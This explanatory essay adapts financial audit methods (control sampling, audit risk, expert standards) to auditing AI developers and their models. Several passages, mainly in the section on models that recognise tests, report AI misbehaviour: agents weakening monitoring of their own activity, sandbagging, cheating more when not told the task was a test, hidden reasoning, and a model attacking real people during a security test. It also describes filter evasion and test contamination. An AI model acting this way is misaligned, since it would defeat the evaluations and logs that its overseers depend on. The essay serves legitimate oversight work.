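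The developer might also have an AI model do part of the reviewing. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, if the company's IT controls are effective. That expectation fits ordinary software, which treats the same input the same way every time, better than it fits an AI reviewer, which might approve a release on one run and object to it on the next. An auditor should sample an AI reviewer's decisions at least as thoroughly as a human reviewer's.

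### How many releases to check

Suppose the auditor picks 25 of the 40 releases at random and finds a proper signed review for every one. How much can the auditor infer about the other 15?

If the developer skipped one review, the auditor misses it whenever that release is among the 15 left out, which happens 15 times in 40, or 37.5% of the time. If it skipped two, both must be among the 15:

15/40 × 14/39 = 13%

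With three skipped reviews, the chance of missing them all falls again:

15/40 × 14/39 × 13/38 = 4.6%

A clean sample of 25 is good evidence against three or more skipped reviews, since it would occur at most 4.6% of the time if there were that many. It is weaker evidence against two and little evidence against one. The auditor would have to check 31 releases to bring the chance of missing both of two skipped reviews below 5%. Bringing the chance of missing a single skipped review down to 5% would require checking 38, and checking all 40 would take little more work.

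For large populations there is a simpler formula. If a share *p* of all reviews failed, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reviews are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

An auditor needs 59 items with no failures to exclude a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 such items, and excluding one in 1,000 takes 2,995. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is large. A developer whose systems make 10,000 small changes a year needs about the same sample as one whose systems make a million.

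The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives an example in which an auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate and tests 60 items. If the auditor finds no failures, they may accept the remaining risk that the true rate is above 5%. If they find two or more, they may consider that risk too high. This threshold is sensible because a control that really fails 5% of the time would produce two or fewer failures in 60 about 42% of the time.

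In practice, audit firms often check fewer items. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts of six large firms. The typical settings they reported imply samples of 22 to 59 items, and the firms usually plan for no failures. A sample of 22 with no failures gives 90% confidence that a control fails less than 10% of the time. A financial auditor can often accept this, since a payment without an approval may still be correct, and the auditor also tests the payments themselves. At the developer, a 10% failure rate would mean four releases without a proper review, and the hospital would surely want to know about them even if all four were safe.

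The firms also disagreed about what to do when a sample contains a failure. Two told Christensen and colleagues that an auditor could double the sample and still call the control effective if no more failures appeared. Another said it typically does not expand the sample, because it would probably find more failures. With only 40 releases, the auditor can avoid the question by checking the remaining 15.

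### Decisions that need a full examination

A random sample is as likely to include a minor bug fix as the launch of the developer's most powerful model. A sample of 25 has only a 23% chance of including all three new models, so the auditor would probably leave out at least one of the year's most consequential decisions.

Those decisions are also where a control is most likely to fail. A reviewer can easily delay a small update for a week, but it is harder to delay a launch that the chief executive has already announced. A good record on small updates is therefore poor evidence of how the safety team behaves when a lot of money depends on its approval.

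The auditor should therefore examine all three launches and sample only from the 37 updates. AS 1105 supports this approach, giving three examples of when auditors might examine every item: when there are a few items of large value, when there is a significant risk and other ways of selecting items would not provide enough evidence, and when the auditor can automate the check. Items picked for their importance are not a representative sample, so three well-run launches would not support any conclusion about the updates.

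For the launches, the auditor would read the full reports, reperform the reviews, and speak to anyone who objected to the release. Checking whether a signature exists takes much less work. A short program could match all 40 releases to their reports and dates, so the auditor would need to sample only when reperforming reviews.

Even a full examination can miss a failure, because the auditor may use the wrong procedure or fail to recognise a visible problem. For example, an auditor who matches all 40 signatures to their releases still doesn't know whether the reviews were any good. A company may also prepare for whatever its auditor checked last time. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

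### Whether the records can be trusted

So far the auditor has relied on the developer's word that there were 40 releases. If there was a 41st that nobody logged, no sample from the log will find it. The PCAOB likewise says that an auditor of accounts cannot discover omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for sales a company left out, an auditor can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the books.

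An auditor can start from the deployment systems, or from the version numbers that customers received, and trace each AI release back to a signed review. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends a similar approach. Auditors obtain a full inventory of the models that the company developed or changed in the period, then compare it with the logs of training runs, the stores of model designs and the deployment systems. After this comparison, they select a sample and check that each model underwent adversarial testing, privacy evaluation and bias assessment before release. The guidelines call for a "representative sample" but don't set its size.

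The auditor and the developer also need to agree on what counts as a release. A developer can change a model's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions or loosening a filter, without giving it a new version number. If the criteria don't cover such changes, a log that meets them can still omit some of the changes that matter most.

Records can also be wrong. Under AS 1105, auditors who use information the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), 17% of the deficiencies inspectors identified in the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles involved too little testing of company data or of the controls over it. These were financial audits, which rely on fairly standard records that auditors have used for decades.

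An auditor of the developer would ask who can edit or delete entries in the release log, and whether reviewers can change the date on their own signatures. The auditor would also need an explanation for any gaps in the log. The auditor might ask the hospital's vendor when each new version arrived, because the developer has less control over outside records. If a version arrived on 3 May but the log lists it under 10 May, a review dated 7 May would appear to have come before release when it actually came after.

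An AI system under audit may be able to interfere with the evidence. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity, which gives auditors a reason to test the integrity of logs before relying on them. An auditor could list every account that can change what the company logs, including those that AI agents use, and examine the changes each one made. The auditor could also have someone perform a few harmless actions that the logs should include, and check whether they appear.

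### When a control has failed

Suppose the auditor finds that one update in May went out without a review. This does not necessarily make the control ineffective, since AS 2201 does not require a control to work without any deviation. The auditor has to judge how serious the failure is.

The PCAOB distinguishes three grades of control deficiency. A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements promptly. A significant deficiency is important enough to merit attention from those who oversee the company's financial reporting. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement. A company with one or more material weaknesses cannot claim that its internal control is effective.

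The grade depends on the harm the unreviewed update could have caused, even if it turned out to be harmless. The auditor would consider how much the update changed, how many people used it, and why it wasn't reviewed. If the reviewer was ill and nobody noticed, the developer needs a deputy reviewer, but if a manager deliberately bypassed the safety team, the auditor has to find out what else that manager bypassed.

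Another control may compensate for the failure. For example, a second team might test every new version within an hour of release and be able to withdraw it. Under AS 2201, a compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to catch a material problem. For the developer, this means the second team's tests would have to reveal a dangerous update before it could cause much harm.

These grades carry over to AI fairly well, with two changes. First, the developer's auditor needs criteria that define an unacceptable release, whereas an accountant can compare a possible misstatement with the company's profits. Second, an opinion on release reviews should cover the whole year. A section 404 opinion applies to the last day of the company's financial year, so a company can repair a broken control in the autumn and still get a favourable opinion, provided the new control has run long enough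 for the auditor to test it. This works for accounts because the company prepares them after the year ends, but a dangerous model released in March would still be in circulation in December.

### What section 404 has cost and achieved

Section 404 has required control audits for more than 20 years. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's attestation between 2019 and 2023. In the year of the change, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. The sample was too small to represent all companies, but other studies also found increases. Companies have internal costs as well, and the burden is proportionally heavier for small companies.

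One member of a company's audit committee told the GAO that the hours the company's auditor spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials answered that the standard had not changed since 2007.

The benefits are harder to measure. The GAO reviewed 100 cases in which companies had to correct published accounts, and in 93 of them management said that its controls were ineffective. This is not strong evidence that weak controls cause bad accounts, because AS 2201 treats the correction of a material error as an indicator of a material weakness. A company that has just made such a correction can hardly call its controls effective.

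Comparing correction rates avoids that problem, but the groups compared differ in size, age and resources, so the figures can't isolate what the attestation contributed. In the SEC's figures for 2014 to 2016, small companies without the attestation made material corrections at an average rate of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.7% for medium-sized companies that had it. The rate was 1.5% for the largest companies, which also had the attestation, and 4% for recently listed companies that were exempt.

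A 2023 study that the GAO cites examined companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. Auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the error or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised after the problem became public. Investors therefore got no warning from control audits in most of the cases where they needed one, though this doesn't mean that two-thirds of favourable opinions are wrong, because most companies never have to correct their accounts. Financial auditors have settled criteria and long experience, so it would be surprising if auditors of AI did better at the start.

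Americans have argued about whether section 404 is worth the money almost since it began. In 2011, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, recommended against exempting medium-sized companies, having found that costs were falling and that the benefits to investors were greater (Claims Journal, 2011). But in 2025 the accounting researcher Abigail Allen told a congressional hearing that the attestation requirement had harmed innovation, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*.

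The SEC has since moved towards the critics' position. Companies now generally need the attestation once public investors hold $75 million of their shares and revenue reaches $100 million, or once those holdings reach $700 million, whatever the revenue. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal to require it only of companies whose publicly held shares are worth more than $2 billion for two consecutive years. Umesh's *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (2026) reports that new listings would be exempt for five years, even technology companies worth more than $1 trillion. The plan was still a proposal in September.

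The SEC estimates that 19.2% of companies would remain subject to the attestation requirement, but they account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares (Hunton, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*). The law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that limited disclosure and no attestation would become the default for about 81% of companies, when Congress meant such relief to be temporary and for new companies. Market value would be a poor way to decide which AI developers need an audit, because a small company can release a dangerous model. It has some logic as a threshold for auditing accounts, since investors can lose more in a bigger company.

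### Combining tests of controls with direct tests

Financial auditors don't rely on controls alone. They also test the accounts directly, and they can do less of this where the controls are good. The audit risk model expresses the trade-off:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines these terms for financial audits, and they apply to the developer with small changes. If the auditor wants to know whether any release had a serious safety flaw, inherent risk is the chance of such a flaw before considering any controls. Control risk is the chance that the safety review would fail to stop it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests of the released models would also miss it. Audit risk is the chance that a flaw exists, gets past both the review and the tests, and the auditor gives the releases a clean opinion.

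Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The auditor puts inherent risk at 80%, because the models are new and powerful, and control risk at 50%, because the reviews seem decent but not excellent. The detection risk that the auditor can allow is then

0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5%

The auditor's own tests must therefore catch at least seven out of eight flaws that the review misses. If the review caught no flaws, control risk would be 100%, and the auditor could allow a detection risk of only 6.25%. If the review missed only 10% of flaws, the allowable detection risk would rise to 62.5%, and fairly light testing would be enough.

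Even for financial accounts, the PCAOB presents a more detailed version of this model as something some auditors find useful for planning, not as a complete formula. For AI, each of the three factors is hard to estimate.

An auditor can estimate the inherent risk of an error in a company's inventory from past errors at that company and at many similar businesses. Inherent risk is harder to estimate for a new AI model, which may have capabilities that none of its predecessors had. There are also few known disasters from which to calculate a rate, so one careful person might reasonably estimate the risk at 20% and another at 80%.

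Control risk is also hard to estimate, even though the auditor has just tested the control. The sample of 25 showed how often the safety team carried out its reviews, not how often a review stops a dangerous release. To estimate that, the auditor would need a number of releases known to be dangerous and a record of how many the reviewers stopped. The developer probably has very few such releases.

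To estimate detection risk, an auditor has to know what the audit tests would miss. The estimate must also be for flaws that the safety team has already missed, which are likely to be the hard ones to find. If the auditor runs the same tests as the developer, those tests will probably miss the same flaws. Detection risk would then be close to 100% and audit risk close to 40%, even though the auditor would have calculated an audit risk of 5%, which was the target.

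The audit risk model is still useful for reasoning about AI. It shows that weak reviews call for more direct testing, and that a second set of tests adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first. But auditors should not skip testing the AI models because they estimate that control risk is low. The PCAOB requires auditors to test every relevant claim in the accounts directly, however good the controls appear to be. Such a rule is more justified for AI, where nobody knows how many dangerous releases a safety review would stop.

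## Testing the AI system itself

Testing a model directly can reveal a problem that every control missed. The auditor of the AI developer already knows that the safety team reviewed test results before each release. But if those tests were poor, the team may still have approved a model that drops allergies from patients' records, and running the model is the surest way to find out.

### What IT auditors can already test

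Compact argues that IT auditors can do much of this with their existing skills. They define the scope, analyse the risks, draw up a work programme, run the tests and report, as in any IT audit. They can feed the system difficult inputs, check whether its outputs stay consistent across scenarios, calculate measures of bias, and use tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision.

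Auditors can run some tests on an AI system without knowing how its model works. For example, Compact's fictional loan software tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with €500 more in monthly income. An auditor can resubmit the application with the higher income and see whether the software approves it. The auditor can also submit the same application ten times, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age.

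The argument is weaker for general-purpose models. Loan software takes a limited set of facts and returns a score, but a chatbot accepts any text. If an auditor asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and it refuses, the auditor has learned only that one wording failed. A specialist might succeed with another wording or by connecting the model to better tools. Auditors call this elicitation, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a short audit can miss capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. An IT auditor working with pharmacists could therefore test the hospital's summaries, but should not try alone to rule out that the model can help with weapons.

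### Turning test results into evidence

An auditor needs some tests that the developer has never seen. If the test questions were in the model's training data, a high score may only show that the model memorised the answers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest that auditors plant "canary" data in the tests, which can later reveal whether a developer trained on them. Auditors should settle their measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that they cannot choose the ones that suit a conclusion.

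The auditor should also repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations. This shows whether the developer ran them as described and can reveal whether it reported only its best results. But even an evaluation that was run and reported properly may measure the wrong thing. For example, a multiple-choice exam on drug allergies tests medical knowledge, while a hospital that uses the model to summarize patient records needs to know whether it copies an allergy from a long, untidy record into a short summary.

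Repeated tests rarely give identical figures. Suppose the developer reports six missed allergies in 6,000 records, and the auditor finds eleven in another 6,000 from the same hospitals. If the true error rate is the same for both sets, chance would split the 17 missed allergies at least this unevenly in the developer's favour about one time in six, so the developer may well have reported its figure honestly. If the auditor found 18, the probability would be only about 1%, and the auditor should ask whether the developer had trained the model on its own test records.

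### What different kinds of access allow

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, much as a customer does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. Black-box tests also work on any type of model and are easy to repeat. They suit the allergy criterion well, since the hospital cares about the summary and not about how the model produced it.

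Gray-box access also lets the auditor examine part of the system behind the output. The auditor might see the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, read the reasoning it wrote before answering, or switch off the filters around it. Word probabilities can show that the model mentioned the allergy but almost left it out. Switching off the filters shows whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that an attacker might get around.

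White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it performs on each input. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need this access to mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it further). Fine-tuning is most useful for testing claims that a model cannot do something. A model that still gives useless advice after specialists train it to help with weapons provides much better evidence of inability than a model that refuses to help.

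Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test findings, to help them target their tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the source code and training procedure as part of white-box access. Readers therefore cannot tell what an auditor saw from the term "white-box access" alone. The audit report should list what the auditor saw, and Casper and colleagues concluded that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results.

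The case for deeper access has become stronger since 2024, when *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* described black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice. Models have since become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) considers black-box tests a useful preliminary check, but argues that tests for behaviour such as deception now require deeper access. Apollo runs such tests and would benefit from the access it asks for, though government testers have run into the same problem.

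Even white-box access has limits, because an auditor can have a model's weights without understanding them. Using the weights to look for deception gives indirect evidence that may be wrong, so the auditor would need to know how often the method raises false alarms and how often it misses real deception.

### Protecting the developer's secrets and the auditor's tests

Developers have good reason to hesitate to share a model's weights, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements that other industries already use, such as having auditors work at the developer's offices or on devices the developer issues and monitors. In mergers, buyers often study confidential files in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space. The people who work there, called a "clean team", stay out of decisions where the information could create a conflict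 of interest. A developer could similarly show its weights to only two specialists on the audit team.

But working on the developer's computers can expose the auditor's tests to the developer, which could then prepare its next model to pass them. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner, can protect both sides' secrets. The developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the tests, and only the agreed results come out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, have tried this with software from OpenMined. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use. For now, auditors of the largest models will probably have to rely on supervised rooms and contracts.

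### Accurate tests that support the wrong conclusion

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues describe four ways that abstraction errors happen, their term for judging a whole company by one component.

Portfolio blindness occurs when the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooks a riskier one. For example, the public chatbot may pass every test while the developer's engineers use an unfiltered research model that can change the company's own code. The research model should appear in the inventory of models from the control tests.

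Configuration drift happens when customers use the same model that the auditor tested, but with different filters, tools or data sources. Suppose an auditor tests a model with a strict filter, and a week later the developer loosens the filter because hospitals complain that it blocks legitimate questions about overdoses. The audit report then describes a configuration that customers no longer use.

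Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. Suppose the summarising software marks a doubtful penicillin allergy as "unconfirmed", which is correct. The hospital's prescribing software accepts only confirmed allergies, which also seems reasonable. Each passes its own tests, but together they let a doctor prescribe penicillin without a warning. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies, so the auditor has to test the model, the connected software and the controls together.

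The fourth error is to mistake strong product security for strong internal security. A developer may check every customer's identity and watch closely for abuse, but leave the model's weights on a poorly protected server. Someone who steals them can bypass all the customer-facing safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies.

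Auditing the whole company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, is the right way to check a claim such as "we manage the risks of our models responsibly". A narrower audit of the summarising software is still useful to the hospital, as long as the auditor tested the software as the hospital uses it and makes no claims about the rest of the company.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

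With access to the developer's servers, an auditor can compare digital fingerprints of the two models' files. Changing even one number in a file changes its fingerprint. But matching fingerprints show only that the weights are the same, so the auditor must also compare the instructions, filters and tools used with each model.

An auditor without such access can compare the behaviour of the tested model and the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues propose doing this with statistical "signatures". The auditor gives both models the same prompts many times and compares how often each answer appears. Suppose the tested model answers a certain prompt with "penicillin" 60% of the time and a substitute model does so 50% of the time. With about 640 answers from each, a standard test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference 95% of the time. Using many different prompts makes a substitute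 easier to detect.

The auditor should send some of these prompts through ordinary customer accounts, ideally including the hospital's. Otherwise a developer could give the auditor's account a more careful model than its customers get.

### How findings expire

The system an auditor tested matches the one in use only until the developer next changes it. For a finding to lapse when its conditions change, the auditor has to name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on, and state in advance which changes require a new review.

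Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A release, a major training run or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Configurations and model behaviour can change at any time, so they need continuous automated monitoring. For the hospital's vendor, this could mean a yearly review of the release process, the full allergy test for every new version, and a small automated test every night.

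The nightly test would catch a sudden failure much sooner than a gradual decline. Suppose it uses 200 new records that list an allergy, and the true omission rate rises from one to three per 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one omission on a given night rises only from 18% to 45%, so one night's result is weak evidence of the change. Over 30 nights, the auditor would expect about 18 omissions instead of six, which is much clearer evidence, but by then the hospital would have used the worse version for a month.

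Nobody has settled how much a system must change before an audit finding no longer applies. If every small adjustment invalidates the finding, the hospital may never have a valid report. If only large changes count, many small ones can add up to a different system without triggering a new test. One sensible compromise is to repeat the full test after a fixed number of small changes, even if none of them seems important.

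### Models that recognise a test

Test results are useful only if the model behaves in the test much as it does for customers. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes two ways a model that detects a test can distort the result. It can deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or it can act safer and more cooperative than it is. In either case, an auditor might give a favourable opinion on a dangerous model.

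AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers anticipated. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This does not mean that the model decided it was being evaluated, or that it behaved differently as a result.

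The effect of test awareness on a model's behaviour is harder to measure. Using white-box methods, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts for the model. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

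*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

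Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective shifted the results substantially, and telling it an incorrect one shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. This may explain peralice's result, because the added sentence also hinted at what the test was for.

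Auditors can make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a realistic simulation of research work at an AI company and found no sabotage of safety research. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would have responded. Replaying conversations works best where future use resembles past use. For the period under audit, an auditor of the hospital's software can avoid the risk of the model recognising a test by checking a random sample of the summaries doctors received.

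Auditors can learn less from a model's written reasoning than they used to. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. If a model can reason that much without writing it down, an auditor cannot assume it failed to notice a test just because its written reasoning doesn't mention one.

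Bad behaviour in a test is evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An auditor who sees such an attack can report that the model is capable of it and sometimes attempts it, although the rate may be different in real use.

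Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Suppose an auditor runs 400 simulated tasks and sees no sabotage. By the sampling formula for controls, this rules out a sabotage rate of 0.75% or more at 95% confidence, but only for similar tasks under test conditions. If the model considered the possibility of a test in 96% of the tasks, it showed no suspicion in only 16. Sixteen clean results rule out only a rate of about 17% or more, and the model may have had suspicions in those tasks that it didn't write down. The auditor can report what happened in the 400 tasks and how often the model suspected a test. To conclude that the model will not sabotage real work, the auditor would need other evidence, such as records of its real work or proof that it lacks the ability even after fine-tuning.

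## How auditors use experts to judge what they cannot judge themselves

Auditors regularly give opinions on figures they could not have produced. A company's accounts may depend on how long its pensioners will live or how much oil lies under a field, and few accountants can estimate either. Auditors therefore hire an actuary or a petroleum engineer and use the findings as evidence. An auditor of AI might similarly hire pharmacists to decide whether a medical summary has left out an allergy, or people skilled at attacking models to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

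An auditor who can't do an expert's work can't fully check it either. Auditing standards therefore specify which parts of the work the auditor must check, and they hold the auditor responsible for the audit opinion even if the expert was wrong.

### The procedure in the standards

Three standards set out much the same procedure for using experts. The IAASB's ISA 620, the most detailed, applies to audits of accounts. The IAASB's ISAE 3000 has a shorter version for other assurance engagements, which would include most AI audits. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers outside specialists in American audits of accounts. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has adopted ISA 620 with a few additions as *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019).

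The auditor first decides whether the audit needs an expert. Auditors can sometimes learn enough from courses, earlier audits or conversations with specialists, but these are unlikely to prepare them to judge a test of whether a model can help make a weapon. Even when the auditor hires an expert, ISAE 3000 requires the partner who leads the engagement to know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion.

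Next, the auditor evaluates the expert's competence, capability and objectivity. Competence is the expert's level of skill and knowledge, which may not extend across a whole field. The FRC gives the example of an actuary who knows property insurance well but has limited expertise in pensions. Similarly, someone who is excellent at extracting patient data from a model may know very little about biological weapons. Capability is whether the expert can use their skill in this engagement, given constraints such as time and resources. Objectivity is whether bias, a conflict of interest or other people's influence might affect the expert's judgement.

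The auditor and the expert then agree on the scope of the work, who will test the data, how they will communicate, and what must stay confidential. For an AI audit, the agreement should also require the expert to report every attempt, including failed ones. Otherwise the auditor may see only the attempts that support a neat conclusion.

When the expert's work is finished, the auditor evaluates its source data, assumptions, methods and conclusions. The data should be relevant, complete and accurate, and the conclusions should fit the other evidence. It helps if the methods are generally accepted in the expert's field. To check these, the auditor can question the expert, read their working papers, watch them work, repeat calculations or ask another expert. If the data are too technical for the auditor to test, the expert may test them, and the auditor reviews how the expert tested them.

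If an expert's work is inadequate, the auditor can ask the expert to do more, carry out other procedures or bring in a second expert. If these steps do not resolve the problem, the auditor may have to modify the opinion. These options do not allow the auditor to replace a specialist's figure for a filter with a more favorable one because the specialist seems too pessimistic.

The auditor keeps sole responsibility for the opinion. Under ISA 620, an auditor who gives a clean opinion may not mention the expert unless the law requires it. ISAE 3000 lets the auditor refer to the expert, but not in a way that suggests the auditor is less responsible. The ISAE 3000 rule seems better for AI audits, because readers have good reason to want to know who attacked the model.

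### New ethics rules for outside experts

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) added detailed rules on experts from outside the audit firm to its international code of ethics in *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert*. IESBA (2025) cites the growing use of such experts on subjects like technology, sustainability and tax as a reason for the change. For assurance engagements, the rules apply to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so they would cover an audit of a developer's releases in 2027 but not one of its releases in 2026.

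The rules forbid accountants from using an outside expert's work if they conclude that the expert lacks the necessary competence, capability or objectivity, or if they cannot determine whether the expert has them. ISA 620 had only implied a ban on using unfit experts, but the IAASB made the ban explicit there and in ISAE 3000, with effect from the same date.

To judge an expert's objectivity, the auditor must get certain information from the expert in writing. In most assurance engagements, this covers the expert's financial interests in the company, conflicts of interest, and past or current work for it. For audits of the accounts of listed companies and other "public interest entities", the list has 15 items, including former jobs at the company, fees that depend on the result, and public statements in its favour. An audit of an AI developer's safety claims would normally require only the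 shorter list, even if the developer is a listed company. The auditor must consider asking for more, and should probably use the longer list every time in a field as small as AI safety.

IESBA's *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025) prohibits an auditor from using an expert's work if the expert refuses, for any reason, to provide the required information. This could exclude some of the best-qualified people in AI. A specialist who has tested a developer's models under a confidential contract may be unable to tell the auditor about that work. Developers that want credible audits should therefore allow specialists to disclose at least that they did the work, when they did it and who paid.

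The auditor doesn't have to verify the disclosures, but must look further if something seems doubtful. Experts may also start work before the auditor has finished evaluating them. IESBA warns that an auditor who then has doubts may face pressure to accept work that is already well advanced. That pressure could be considerable if a model launch is a week away.

IESBA makes no exemption for new fields. According to the Hong Kong accountants' institute, HKICPA, stakeholders asked for a transitional exemption because sustainability experts were scarce, and IESBA replied that this would be against the public interest. IESBA does accept that a new field may lack professional bodies, standards and recognised reputations, in which case the auditor can consider the expert's experience in a similar or established field. For example, years of penetration testing at banks would be relevant to assessing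 whether an outsider could steal a model's weights, but much less relevant to assessing whether the model deceives its users.

The rules for outside experts apply to only some people with technical skills. The PCAOB treats information technology as a specialised area of auditing, so the auditor supervises IT specialists as members of the team. IESBA classifies specialists by the work they do. A specialist who inspects the release log under the auditor's direction is performing audit procedures, so they belong to the team and must meet the full independence rules. A specialist who attacks the model using their own methods, and whose results the auditor then evaluates, is an outside expert. The same person could fill either role, so the auditor should decide which one applies before the work begins.

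### The auditee's own experts

A developer may give the auditor a favorable report from a well-known outside testing company that it hired before launch. Even if the testers were skilled and honest, they were the developer's experts, and IESBA treats their work as information from management. The auditor can use it as evidence but needs to test it more. The auditor also can't normally hire the same testers to assess their own report. Safeguards may not be able to fix some threats to objectivity, and the FRC gives the example of a person who played a significant role in preparing the audited information.

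How much the auditor needs to test the expert's report depends on the risk of error, the importance of the work to the auditor's conclusion, the expert's skill, and the company's ability to influence the result. PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) illustrates the company's influence with two cases. In the first, an oil company employs an engineer to estimate its reserves, bases much of the engineer's pay on company earnings, and has the engineer report to the chief financial officer. In the second, a manufacturer gets its pension figures from an experienced actuary at a respected firm that has no other ties to it. The auditor needs stronger evidence in the engineer's case. The same reasoning applies to a head of safety testing whose bonus depends on launching the model on time.

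The auditee sometimes pays for a specialist the auditor chose. IESBA still counts that person as the auditor's expert, but the auditor should consider whether the payment gives the auditee influence over the work.

### Checking a specialist's claim about a filter

Suppose a developer claims that a filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with weapons. The auditor knows some statistics but has never attacked a model, so they hire a specialist. The specialist sends 300 harmful prompts and reports that the filter missed three and therefore blocks 99%.

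The auditor can start with the arithmetic. If the filter really misses a share *p* of such prompts, the chance of three or fewer misses in 300 is

Σ C(300, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 3

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 2.6%, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate. The test is good evidence that the filter blocks at least 97.4% of such prompts, which is less than the 99% the developer claimed. A filter that missed 2%, twice the permitted rate, would do at least this well about one time in seven. To support the developer's claim at 95% confidence, the specialist would need no more than three misses in 773 prompts.

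These figures are valid only if the 300 prompts are a random sample of the requests the filter has to stop, so the auditor should ask who chose them. If they came from the developer, its engineers may have used the same prompts to improve the filter. The auditor doesn't need to understand how the filter works to find out when each prompt was written and whether the developer had seen it.

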